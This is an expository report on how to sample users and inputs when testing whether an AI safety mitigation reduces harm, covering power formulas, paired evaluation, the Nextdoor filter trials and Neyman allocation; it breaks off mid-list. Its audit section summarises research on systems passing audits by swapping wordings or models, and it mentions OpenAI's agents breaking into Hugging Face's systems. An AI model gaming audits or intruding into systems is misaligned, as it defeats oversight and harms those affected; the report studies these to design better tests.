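# Choosing which users and inputs to sample when testing whether an AI safety mitigation reduces harm

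## What is measured, and why the choice of cases matters

A safety mitigation is any change to an AI system meant to reduce harm, such as adding an output filter or a warning, rewording the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), or retraining the model. Testing a mitigation means comparing how often harm occurs with and without it. Developers can seldom do this for every user and input, because someone has to judge each outcome, and judges such as clinicians and security specialists are slow and expensive. They test a sample instead, and how they choose it affects what they can learn. A sample that quickly shows whether a filter works at all may give a poor estimate of how many people it will protect.

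OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes retraining GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, OpenAI estimated that the update cut undesired responses by 65% in real use. On a set of challenging conversations (n=677), clinicians found a reduction of 39%. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 challenging conversations, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. These figures differ in more than the sample. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons were with an earlier GPT-5, and a clinician and an automated grader may apply the same standard differently. But OpenAI chose the challenging conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses,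 and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

### Terms, and an invented population

The unit is whatever the tester samples, whether a user, a conversation or a single prompt. The choice of unit affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, a rate seven times as high by user as by message. Related units also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recomputed the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in sampling) for a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found it three times as large after accounting for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift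 in Language Models* (2026) accounts for paraphrases of the same question by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. A tester who draws ten conversations from each user should similarly treat the user as the unit.

The pool is the set of units available for selection, before anyone knows their outcomes. The harm rate is the share of units in which the defined harm occurs. Even experts can disagree about what meets the definition; the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. The average effect is the harm rate without the mitigation minus the harm rate with it, over the whole population of interest, so a positive number means less harm. The conditional effect, also known as the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), is the same difference among units with given features, such as conversations that mention medication.

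The examples from here on use one invented population of a million conversations, and all calculations on it were made for this report. High-risk conversations make up 1% of the population, and in these the mitigation cuts the harm rate from 5% to 3%. In the other 99%, harm is very rare and the mitigation has no effect.

| Group | Conversations | Harm rate, off | Harm rate, on | Harms, off | Harms, on |
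|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 5% | 3% | 500 | 300 |
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 198 | 198 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.0698% | 0.0498% | 698 | 498 |

The average effect is a drop of 0.02 percentage points, or 200 fewer harms per million conversations, which cuts total harm by 29%. The conditional effect is a drop of 2 percentage points among high-risk conversations and zero among the rest. High-risk conversations make up 1% of the pool and account for 72% of the harm. A real tester would know none of these rates beforehand and would have at best a rough guide to which conversations are high-risk. Rates this low are plausible. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that figure counts people at risk, only some of whom receive a bad response.

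### Four questions that call for different samples

A tester may want to know whether the mitigation reduces harm on average, by how much, for whom, and whether it makes anyone worse off. Testers often have to use one experiment to answer all four questions, and it is rarely equally suited to each.

Testing a mitigation only on high-risk conversations, where harm is common, can give the wrong answer about whether it reduces harm on average. In the invented population, this test would give the right answer. It would give the wrong one if the mitigation also raised the harm rate in ordinary conversations from 0.02% to a little over 0.04%, because that increase would produce 200 new harms across 990,000 conversations and cancel the whole benefit.

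Estimating the size of the reduction takes more data than detecting it, and the tester must also know how the sample relates to the population. For example, a fall of 2 points among high-risk conversations is correct for that group. To get the figure for all million conversations, the tester has to multiply it by the share that are high-risk, and needs a source for that share.

To learn for whom the mitigation works, the tester needs enough cases from every group of interest, and random sampling is an inefficient way to get them when a group is rare. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 high-risk ones, about five of which would involve harm with the mitigation off. A group of 100 is far too small to distinguish a 5% harm rate from a 3% one.

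By contrast, testing whether a mitigation makes anyone worse off requires cases that look safe. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools after failures. It splits the change in average performance into two terms. The first is the old version's failure rate times the average change on the tasks it failed, and the second is its success rate times the average change on the tasks it got right. The sum can be positive while the second term is negative, so an agent can pass a test of average improvement and still have lost abilities. The same algebra applies to harm. A mitigation that removed 300 harms from the invented population and caused 100 new ones would show the same net reduction of 200. The new harms could appear only among the 999,302 conversations that were harmless with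 the mitigation off. A file of known failures, which is what most teams have when they build a fix, cannot contain any of those conversations.

### Random assignment, and how many units it takes

A tester can observe a human user with the mitigation or without it, but not both, because someone who has read a warning cannot go back to not having read it. Wang (2025) remarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people do not completely forget their earlier thoughts, and that nobody can undo a medical treatment to get a second independent result. The tester instead turns the mitigation on for a random subset of users, leaves it off for the rest, and compares the two groups' harm rates. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the mitigation has an effect.

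Random assignment, which is easy to confuse with random selection, makes the comparison fair among the users in the test, however they were chosen. It does not make those users resemble the rest of the population. For example, a test on 2,000 people who had already complained about the system can assign them properly at random and still give a misleading estimate of the average effect on everyone else.

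How many units such a test needs follows from a standard formula. Miller derives a general version for language-model evaluations. For a yes-or-no harm, with a separate group in each arm, it becomes:

n per arm = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

Here p0 is the harm rate without the mitigation and p1 the rate with it. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a yes-or-no outcome in the two arms. The denominator is the square of the average effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample if the variances stay about the same. The constant 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect the effect in 80% of repetitions (its power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in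 total. The square of that total, before rounding, is 7.85.

In the invented population, the formula gives about 235,000 conversations per arm, or 470,000 in all. The expected harm counts show why so many are needed. With samples of this size, the tester expects 164 harms with the mitigation off and 117 with it on, a difference of 47. If the test were repeated, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 17, so the expected difference is about 2.8 times the typical shift due to chance.

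Even a successful test of this size only partly answers the second question. If the estimate exactly matched the true reduction of 0.02 percentage points, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.006 to 0.034, so the mitigation might prevent anywhere from 60 to 340 harms per million conversations.

Small random samples do much worse. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, measure the difficulty by the relative error, which is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by the probability being estimated. For an event with probability p, it equals √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks. They add that when p is tiny, the most likely estimate is zero. With the mitigation off, the harm rate is 0.0698%, so the relative error of one draw is about 38, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations has an even chance of containing no harm.

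### Running the same input twice

A prompt has no memory. The tester can run it with the mitigation on, run it again with the mitigation off, and compare the two outcomes, a design called paired evaluation. Write Y1 for the outcome with the mitigation and Y0 for the outcome without it, each counted as 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The variance of the difference within a pair is:

Var(Y1 − Y0) = Var(Y1) + Var(Y0) − 2Cov(Y1, Y0)

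With separate groups, the covariance between the arms is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two arms' variances. If the same inputs tend to go wrong in both arms, the covariance is positive and twice its value is subtracted from that sum. The number of pairs required falls in proportion to the variance.

When that happens is partly an empirical matter. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, examined it in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households learn how to behave, with and without a universal basic income. A random seed is the number that fixes every chance event in such a program, and Sharma ran both versions on the same 22 seeds. The paired outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In the version where the government pursued both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth (a measure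 of inequality from 0 to 1) by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when it ignored the pairing. According to the underlying theorem, pairing gains nothing at zero correlation and does worse than independent runs at negative correlation. Evaluators should not expect correlations as high as 0.99 from a chatbot, because these come from one simulator and one policy, and the seed seems to have influenced which of a few tax regimes the government adopted whether or not a basic income was available.

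Studies of language models find smaller gains from pairing. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard where all models answer the same questions. A paired test needed fewer questions than the unpaired formula gave, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) likewise reports that the unpaired design increased the variance in nearly all the cases it examined. Kotawala also describes an easy mistake. Several common calculators return a sample size per arm, and a user who multiplies it by one minus the correlation to adjust for pairing gets half the pairs the test needs.

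In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had two models use the same random numbers to pick each successive word. For two Llama models of different sizes answering computer-science questions, this cut the samples needed for a given error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for closely related models and was essentially zero for very different ones. This is mildly encouraging for mitigation tests, because the systems with and without the mitigation are usually closely related. However, a mitigation that adds a long system prompt may change the model's word probabilities enough to lose much of the benefit.

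### Why only pairs that differ count

Pairing helps most when the mitigation is an output filter, which blocks some of the model's responses without changing the model. The tester can run the filter on recorded responses, so both arms start from the same prompts and responses. If the mitigation in the invented population is such a filter and can only remove harms, about 39,000 pairs are enough, compared with 235,000 conversations in each arm of the randomised test.

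Most of those pairs contribute nothing, because the response is either harmless in both arms or harmful in both because the filter missed it. The estimated effect is the number of pairs with harm only when the mitigation is off, minus the number with harm only when it is on, divided by the total number of pairs. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs that differ. If the mitigation had no effect on balance, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either arm. In 39,000 replayed conversations, the tester expects about eight differing pairs, all in the filter's favour. Six out of six in one direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold, and the probability of finding at least six is 79%. The exact calculation therefore agrees with the formula, even though the result depends on only a handful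 of conversations.

That threshold is somewhat artificial. A tester who is certain that the filter cannot add harm needs only one differing pair to know that it removes some, and about 8,000 replayed conversations give an 80% chance of finding one. The larger number is the right one to plan with when the tester is less certain, as testers often should be, because a refusal can itself harm somebody in a crisis. Replay also stops at the response, so it cannot show whether a user who was refused rephrased the request, gave up or got worse.

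*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a real test close to the replay design. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, a safety filter ran in shadow on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, classifying real queries without acting on them. Its refusal rate was 0.05%. At a similar rate per conversation, 39,000 replayed conversations would contain about 20 refusals. To measure the average effect, judges would have to read only those 20, because any response that the filter lets through is identical in both arms. To measure the harm rate itself, they would have to look at the rest as well. When only the average effect is needed, the replay design reduces judges' time far more than it reduces the number of conversations.

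Pairing helps much less when the mitigation changes the response itself, as a new system prompt or a retrained model does. The tester then has to generate two fresh responses, and Miller notes that separately generated responses covary only through the prompt. That shared prompt still makes pairing useful on an exam, where some questions are hard for every model, but it helps much less with rare harms. Suppose that every conversation within a group carries the same risk, and that a high-risk conversation is harmful 5% of the time with the mitigation off and 3% of the time with it on. Both responses are rarely harmful, so pairing reduces the requirement only from 235,000 per arm to about 229,000 pairs, a saving of under 3%. The saving would be larger if a few prompts failed almost every time and the rest almost never, or if the tester could use the same random numbers to generate both responses.

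A tester can also run each prompt several times. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the model's answers, and finds that in paired comparisons the answers are usually the larger source. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make a test much more sensitive. In the invented population, running every prompt ten times in each arm would reduce the number of prompts needed from 229,000 to about 24,000. This would help a tester who has too few prompts but not one who has too few judges, because the number of responses to judge would stay at around 460,000 to 470,000.

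With freshly generated pairs, harm that appears only when the mitigation is on doesn't show that the mitigation made that user worse off. Among 229,000 such pairs, the tester would expect about 156 conversations with harm only when the mitigation is off and about 110 with harm only when it is on. Those 110 arise by chance, because by construction the mitigation lowered each group's risk or left it unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A similar test that ran the invented population twice with the mitigation off would yield about 154 conversations with harm only in the first run and about 154 with harm only in the second. To show that a mitigation makes some kind of conversation worse, the tester has to run such conversations repeatedly, or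 pool many similar ones, and show that their harm rate went up.

### Four answers

Uncertainty about a unit's outcome is reducible, or epistemic, to the extent that more data would remove it. For example, a tester may have seen too few conversations about eating disorders to know their harm rate. Uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric, to the extent that the outcome would stay random even with more data. For example, the same prompt may draw a harmful response one time in twenty, and no amount of data would let the tester predict which responses will be harmful.

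A selection rule, which the machine-learning literature calls an acquisition function, determines which units the tester tests next. A unit's inclusion probability is the probability that the rule selects it. There are four main rules. The tester can draw at random, with the same inclusion probability for every unit. The tester can draw more heavily where outcomes vary most, then correct the average by reweighting, which divides each outcome by its unit's inclusion probability. A tester with several surrogate models, which predict outcomes using little compute, can pick the units on which the models' estimates differ most (those with the largest ensemble spread). Or the tester can pick the units where harm looks most likely. Every rule except the random draw needs some prior idea of where variance, disagreement or harm lies, and testers often get it from a pilot, a small first sample used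 to decide how to draw the rest.

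## The case for a random sample

The main argument for drawing units at random is that the tester doesn't need a theory of where harm occurs. If every unit in a pool of N has the same probability n/N of entering a sample of n, the expected number of harms in the sample is n/N times the number in the pool. Dividing by n gives the pool's harm rate, so the sample's harm rate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws, although any single draw may be far off. This holds whether harm is spread evenly or confined to a kind of conversation that nobody has thought of. If the tester also assigns the mitigation at random, the difference in harm rate between the two arms is an unbiased estimate of the mitigation's average effect.

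A selection rule lacks this protection if it gives some units no chance of being chosen. Suppose a classifier recognises only 8,000 of the 10,000 high-risk conversations in the invented population, and the tester never looks at the other 2,000. The mitigation prevents 200 harms per million conversations, but the test can find only the 160 among the recognised ones. A larger sample would make the tester more confident in the figure of 160, and the data would not reveal the other 40.

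Every group can appear in a random sample. A group that makes up one in a thousand conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 3,000. One conversation is far too few to measure an effect, but it may be enough for someone reading the sample to notice a problem that nobody had defined.

A developer can also use a random sample to investigate any question about the pool, within the limits of the sample's size, including questions that come up after the test has finished. A developer who tested a mitigation only on conversations about self-harm might later wonder whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests for information about medication, but those conversations may contain hardly any such requests.

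### Two trials on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social platform whose members use their real names and talk to people in nearby neighbourhoods. Each trial had 100,000 members. Both tested filters for offensive content that comes close to breaking the platform's rules. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while the two academics controlled the analysis.

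The first trial, in 2022, tested a filter that hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a Nextdoor model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Members in the United States entered the trial when they opened a thread containing such a comment, and Nextdoor randomly turned the filter on for half of them. Over the next 30 days, members with the filter viewed an average of 2.070 offensive comments, 12% fewer than the 2.354 viewed by members without it. The reduction was probably this small because many people saw each comment before anyone reported it. The filter had no significant effect on eleven other outcomes, including visits to the site, how much members read and wrote, and how many offensive comments they wrote themselves.

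The second trial began in November 2023 and used a much stronger filter. Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared. The filter hid anything that scored 0.70 or above from the newsfeed. Members in four English-speaking countries entered the trial when they visited any part of the site. Over 60 days, members viewed an average of 0.085 offensive posts without the filter and 0.004 with it, a 95% reduction. The averages for offensive comments were 0.237 without the filter and 0.071 with it.

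Grüning and Katsaros's summary reports no significant effects on the thirteen other outcomes, but their detailed results include one. The average toxicity of the comments that members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it (p = .005). This is probably just because the filter hides the most toxic comments, which lowers the average for the rest. Members' visits, reading and writing did not detectably change.

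These null results are stronger evidence for some outcomes than for others. According to the paper, trials of this size can reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the first trial, members averaged about 25 sessions with a standard deviation of about 38, so 0.02 standard deviations is about 3% of the average. They wrote only about 0.012 offensive comments each, with a standard deviation of about 0.34, so the same threshold is more than half the average. The trial is therefore good evidence that filtering does not drive people away, but much weaker evidence that it leaves offensive writing unchanged, since a fall of a third could easily have gone undetected.

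Nextdoor randomised individual members, so people who wrote offensive comments still had an audience outside the filtered group. If the filter ran for everyone, those people might get fewer replies and write differently. Testing this would require randomising whole neighbourhoods.

### What a targeted sample would have gained and missed

The filter could have helped some members and put off others, leaving no change on average. To check this in the first trial, Grüning and Katsaros divided members by how often they had visited in the previous 30 days, whether they had written anything, and whether they had viewed offensive comments. They then looked for three-way interactions, which would mean that the filter's effect on behaviour over time differed between groups, and found no significant ones for any outcome. The result for views of offensive comments is a little surprising, since a filter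 would presumably remove more views for people who see more of them. The test may not have been very sensitive.

Separate analyses of seven groups in the second trial, using 40,000 of the members, again found no change in visits or in how much people read or wrote. Such analyses can show whether an effect is detectable within each group, but they do not directly test whether the effect differs between groups.

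Only 2,828 of those 40,000 members, or 7%, had viewed any offensive content in the 30 days before the trial. The filter had the most to filter out for these members. The smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it was about six times as large among them as in the full trial of 100,000. A trial that enrolled 100,000 previously exposed members would have avoided this problem and been the better design for learning whether filtering changes the behaviour of people who encounter offensive content.

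A targeted sample would also have left out most of the people in the actual trial, because 27,542 of the 40,000 had not visited Nextdoor in the previous 30 days and so had no recent exposure on which to base a prediction. Some of them may have stayed away because of what they had read there earlier. Platforms also worry that filtering reduces engagement in general, and the evidence against this comes largely from members a targeted sample would have excluded.

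The first trial was a compromise between the two designs. It enrolled only members who had opened a thread with a filterable comment. Of these members, 41% had viewed offensive comments in the previous month, though this is only loosely comparable with the 7% because the two trials define "offensive" differently. The enrollment rule excluded people the filter could not directly affect, without requiring Nextdoor to predict who would benefit. The result applies only to members who open such threads.

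### What a sample of 45 can show

Most tests of user-facing mitigations are much smaller than this. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied a browser extension that sends each ChatGPT or Claude response to a second model, which flags problems such as overconfidence, flattery and possible fabrication. They recruited paid participants who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. Of the 419 people who started the eligibility survey, 134 qualified and 45 installed the extension and completed the study. The extension recorded its flags for a week without showing them, then showed them to participants for a second week.

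Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed less clearly. They asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged responses in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .321). Everyone had the hidden week first and there was no control group, so even a significant difference could have come from a change in what people were using the chatbot for, or from knowing that researchers were watching. Elangovan and colleagues therefore present the changes as descriptive, not causal.

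Random assignment would have solved that problem, but the sample would still have been too small. By the formula used for the invented population, distinguishing 8.7% from 10.8% takes about 3,100 flagged responses in each arm, around three times what the study had in each week. The true requirement is higher because responses to the same person are related. Rare harms need even larger samples. If none of 45 randomly chosen users were harmed, the harm could still affect up to about 6% of users (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

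Small studies can still help explain why people behave as they do, which Nextdoor's logs don't record. Elangovan and colleagues learned from participants' comments that some took "No issues detected" as a sign that a response was accurate, when it meant only that the second model had found none of the problems on its list. Participants also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week; the average fell from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. The extension may therefore lead some people to check less, and a larger trial could test this.

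### When the tested party knows the test

There is another reason to sample at random when the party being tested has an interest in the result. A platform that knows what an audit measures can improve its measured results without reducing the harm.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, model an audit of a recommender system. The auditor scores the posts that a platform recommends and requires the average score to stay at or below a limit. The platform can present the same harmful post with different wordings, captions or thumbnails. They prove that if two equivalent versions receive different scores, the platform can lower its average by switching to the lower-scoring one, with no change in harm. In their main example, a harmful post scores 0.95 originally and 0.15 when altered. With a limit of 0.15, the platform can pass the audit while recommending only the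 altered post.

Their remedy, the semantic envelope, gives every version of a post the highest score that any equivalent version receives. They prove that this is the mildest possible correction among those that treat equivalent versions alike and never lower a score. It also gives a bound on harm:

share of recommendations that are harmful ≤ (average envelope score) / α + η

Here α is the lowest envelope score among the harmful groups of equivalent posts, and η is an upper limit on the share of recommendations whose harm label is wrong. In the example, α is 0.85 and all labels are correct, so a platform that passes with a limit of 0.20 can have at most 24% harmful recommendations. Across 500 artificial catalogues of posts with the same limit, a platform pursuing its own benefit recommended only harmful content under the direct scores, while an average of 11.6% of its recommendations were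 harmful under the envelope. Burnat and Davidson did not test a real platform, and the bound depends on how well the auditor judges which posts are equivalent.

This result concerns the metric rather than the choice of cases. Burnat and Davidson explicitly set sampling error aside, and random sampling would not have helped in their example. A thousand recommendations drawn at random from the platform that shows only the altered post would have an average score of 0.15, which would be an accurate estimate of the metric even though all thousand would be harmful.

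A different kind of manipulation does affect which cases to choose. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that answers an auditor's queries and then replaces its model with another that gives the same answers to those queries. The auditor wants to know the gap between two groups in the rate of positive decisions. The paper proves that if the platform's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries beats random sampling, even one that adapts to earlier answers, because the answers to the tested queries give no information about the answers to the rest.

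This supports random sampling only in a limited sense. A random sample does not stop the platform from changing its behaviour on anything the auditor did not test. The proof also covers models that give yes-or-no decisions, and its extension to chatbots is plausible but unproven. Secrecy about the auditor's expectations matters as well. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that if a platform knows which models an auditor would find believable, and at least one of them is fair, it can present a fair one and appear both fair and honest.

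A practical argument for random sampling is that a developer cannot tell which conversations to prepare for if testers draw fresh ones at random from live traffic. If the developer knows that testers will examine only conversations flagged for self-harm, it can improve how its system handles those and neglect the rest.

### Which population the sample represents

A random sample represents the pool it was drawn from, which may not be the population of interest. Logged traffic is the closest to real use, but it omits people who have already left and records how users behaved under the old system. Even the second Nextdoor trial covered only members with English-language settings who visited during a five-day window, which favours frequent visitors. Benchmarks are further from real use, because a random draw from one represents only the prompts its writers chose to include. The confidence interval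 does not measure how much those prompts differ from real traffic.

A third option is to have a language model play the user. This is cheap and gives the tester as many conversations as needed, with the mitigation on or off. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. When they changed only the model playing the customer, the GPT-4o agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

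For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running each task five times with a simulated user, which gave success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, or 50% on average. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall averages are fairly close, but the gap within each level was larger, averaging 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on tasks at the 60% level it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Some of this gap probably comes from running each task only five times, because a task that failed every time may succeed on a sixth attempt even with the same simulated user.

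That artefact cannot explain why the gap varied between groups of people who did the same tasks. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Simulated conversations and those with people failed for different reasons too. The authors examined 45 failures of each kind and attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it.

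The study covers one agent and one kind of task, but a larger study had similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

A mitigation test compares results with and without the mitigation, so an error of the same size in both cancels out. But the error will not cancel if simulated users rarely get into the situations that the mitigation addresses. A warning meant for people who are angry, confused or in distress may appear to have no effect when the simulated users are patient and polite. A larger random sample of these users would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

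### Who can pay for it

The main objection to random sampling is the work it takes. In the invented population, a randomised test needs about 235,000 conversations in each arm. If a clinician spent five minutes judging each conversation, the test would take about 39,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work, nearly all of it spent reading harmless conversations.

Supporters reply that judging outcomes is the expensive part, and that a platform can often automate it. Nextdoor counted views and posts from its logs, so adding members to the trial cost little. A company with millions of users can run a similar trial on a chatbot with an automated grader, and can stop it early if it uses a statistical method designed for that. Automated grading works better for common outcomes than for rare ones. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 1,000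 false alarms per million conversations in the invented population, compared with 698 real harms when the mitigation is off. The company would still need people to check the flagged conversations, though that is far less work than reading every conversation.

Supporters of random sampling can admit that small evaluators do not have this option. They usually have no traffic to sample from and no way to turn the mitigation on for some users and off for others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how restricted outside access can be even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

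Goyal and colleagues also tested which resources help an auditor most. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their number of queries, computing power, and access to the tested model's internal workings. Data and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions, but internal access was decisive for detecting a developer who swaps in false answers. The average effect of a mitigation is also a difference between two averages, so an outside evaluator estimating it may gain more from a random sample of the platform's logs, with a record of who had the mitigation, than from internal access to the model.

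## The case for sampling by variance and reweighting

When a random sample is impractical, a tester can select users or inputs more often if they are likely to add more to the estimate's error, then reweight the outcomes to correct for the uneven selection. This keeps the main advantage of a random sample, which is that the estimate is right on average. If the tester guesses wrongly about where harm occurs, the estimate is less precise but still not biased.

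### How reweighting removes the bias

Suppose a pool contains N conversations. Let yᵢ be 1 if conversation i is harmful and 0 if it is not, let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, and let sᵢ be 1 if the tester selects it and 0 otherwise. The reweighted estimate of the harm rate is:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ sᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

Conversations outside the sample add zero to the sum, so the tester needs outcomes only for the sampled ones. Over repeated draws, sᵢ averages πᵢ, the conversation's inclusion probability. Each term therefore averages πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, which is yᵢ, and the average estimate equals the pool's true harm rate. For example, if high-risk conversations have a one in two chance of selection and ordinary ones a one in ten chance, the tester counts each high-risk harm as two and each ordinary harm as ten.

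The proof requires the tester to know every unit's inclusion probability, so units have to be drawn at random, not picked by hand. Every unit must also have some chance of selection, unless the tester already knows its outcome. In the example where the classifier misses 2,000 of the 10,000 high-risk conversations, a tester who samples the unrecognised conversations at a low rate and reweights gets an estimate that averages the full 200 prevented harms instead of 160.

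The idea goes back to survey statistics. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, compared random sampling with purposive selection, in which statisticians choose districts whose averages on known characteristics match those of the whole country. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had tried this with 29 of Italy's 214 districts and found the results unsatisfactory. Neyman pointed out that standard errors have no meaning without some random selection. Bowley's earlier work had considered only samples in which each group's share matched its share of the population, and Neyman dropped this restriction. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review of the field's history, credits Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

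### How much of the sample each group should get

Without that restriction, the tester can choose whatever shares make the estimate most precise. Divide the pool into groups, and let Wₕ be a group's share of the pool, σₕ the standard deviation of its outcomes, and nₕ the number of its units in the sample. If the tester draws at random within each group, the variance of the reweighted estimate is:

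variance = Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ

Sampling one more unit from group h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, the tester can improve the estimate without enlarging the sample by moving a unit from the second group to the first. The variance is lowest when the reduction is the same in every group, which makes nₕ proportional to Wₕσₕ, the group's size times its standard deviation. This is called Neyman allocation, and with n units in total it gives a variance of (Σ Wₕσₕ)²/n.

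The tester needs to know only the ratios between the standard deviations, which can be estimated from a pilot if the pilot contains some harm.

For a mitigation, the standard deviation that counts is that of the difference between the arms. With separate groups of users in each arm, its square is p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1), the sum of the two arms' variances. In the invented population, this gives:

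| Group | Share of population | Standard deviation of difference | Product | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1% | 0.277 | 0.0028 | 12% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.020 | 0.0198 | 88% |

The products add up to 0.0226. The required sample is 7.85 × 0.0226² / 0.0002², or about 100,000 conversations per arm, compared with 235,000 for a random sample. At five minutes per conversation, a clinician would need about 17,000 hours to judge both arms, down from 39,000.

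The test would use about 24,500 high-risk conversations across both arms, but a million conversations contain only 10,000, so the tester would have to draw from about 2.5 million conversations with the same mix. If only one million were available, the tester could split all 10,000 high-risk conversations between the arms and add ordinary ones until each arm had about 115,000.

### Why the saving is only 2.3-fold

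The saving is limited by the need to sample ordinary conversations, even though high-risk conversations account for 72% of the harm and all of the benefit. The tester doesn't know that the mitigation has no effect on ordinary conversations, and has to estimate that too. About 88,000 ordinary conversations per arm would contain around 18 harms, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six between the arms. Each of those harms represents about 11 in the population, so ordinary conversations would typically throw the estimate off by about 67 harms per million, compared with about 25 for high-risk conversations.

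A tester who knew the exact harm rates in high-risk conversations would still need about 77,000 ordinary conversations per arm, so sampling the high-risk group more heavily cannot remove this requirement.

The standard deviations also differ much less than the harm rates, because the standard deviation of a rare outcome grows with the square root of its rate. With the mitigation off, harm is 250 times as common in high-risk conversations as in ordinary ones, but the standard deviation of the difference is only 14 times as large. If harm in ordinary conversations were a tenth as common, at 0.002%, random sampling would require about 165,000 conversations per arm and Neyman allocation about 16,000. The method therefore works best when the tester can identify a large group that is almost perfectly safe.

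The method reduces the sample size less when the classifier misidentifies high-risk conversations. With the classifier that misses 2,000 of them but wrongly includes none, the tester would need about 130,000 conversations per arm, still far fewer than 235,000. The estimate remains unbiased.

Wrong judgements matter more here than in a random sample. If judges wrongly call one harmless conversation in a thousand harmful, they will record about 88 false harms among the ordinary conversations in each arm, compared with 18 real ones. The tester will then count each false harm as 11. If false harms were equally common in both arms, they would cancel on average, but they would still make the estimated difference between the arms much noisier.

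### Active testing

Neyman allocation treats every unit in a group alike. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, instead gave each unit its own probability of selection and updated it as results came in. They wanted to estimate a fixed model's average loss, a numerical measure of its errors, without labelling the whole test set. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a surrogate model to predict the correct answer for each input.
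2. Use it to calculate the expected loss of the tested model on every input not yet labelled.
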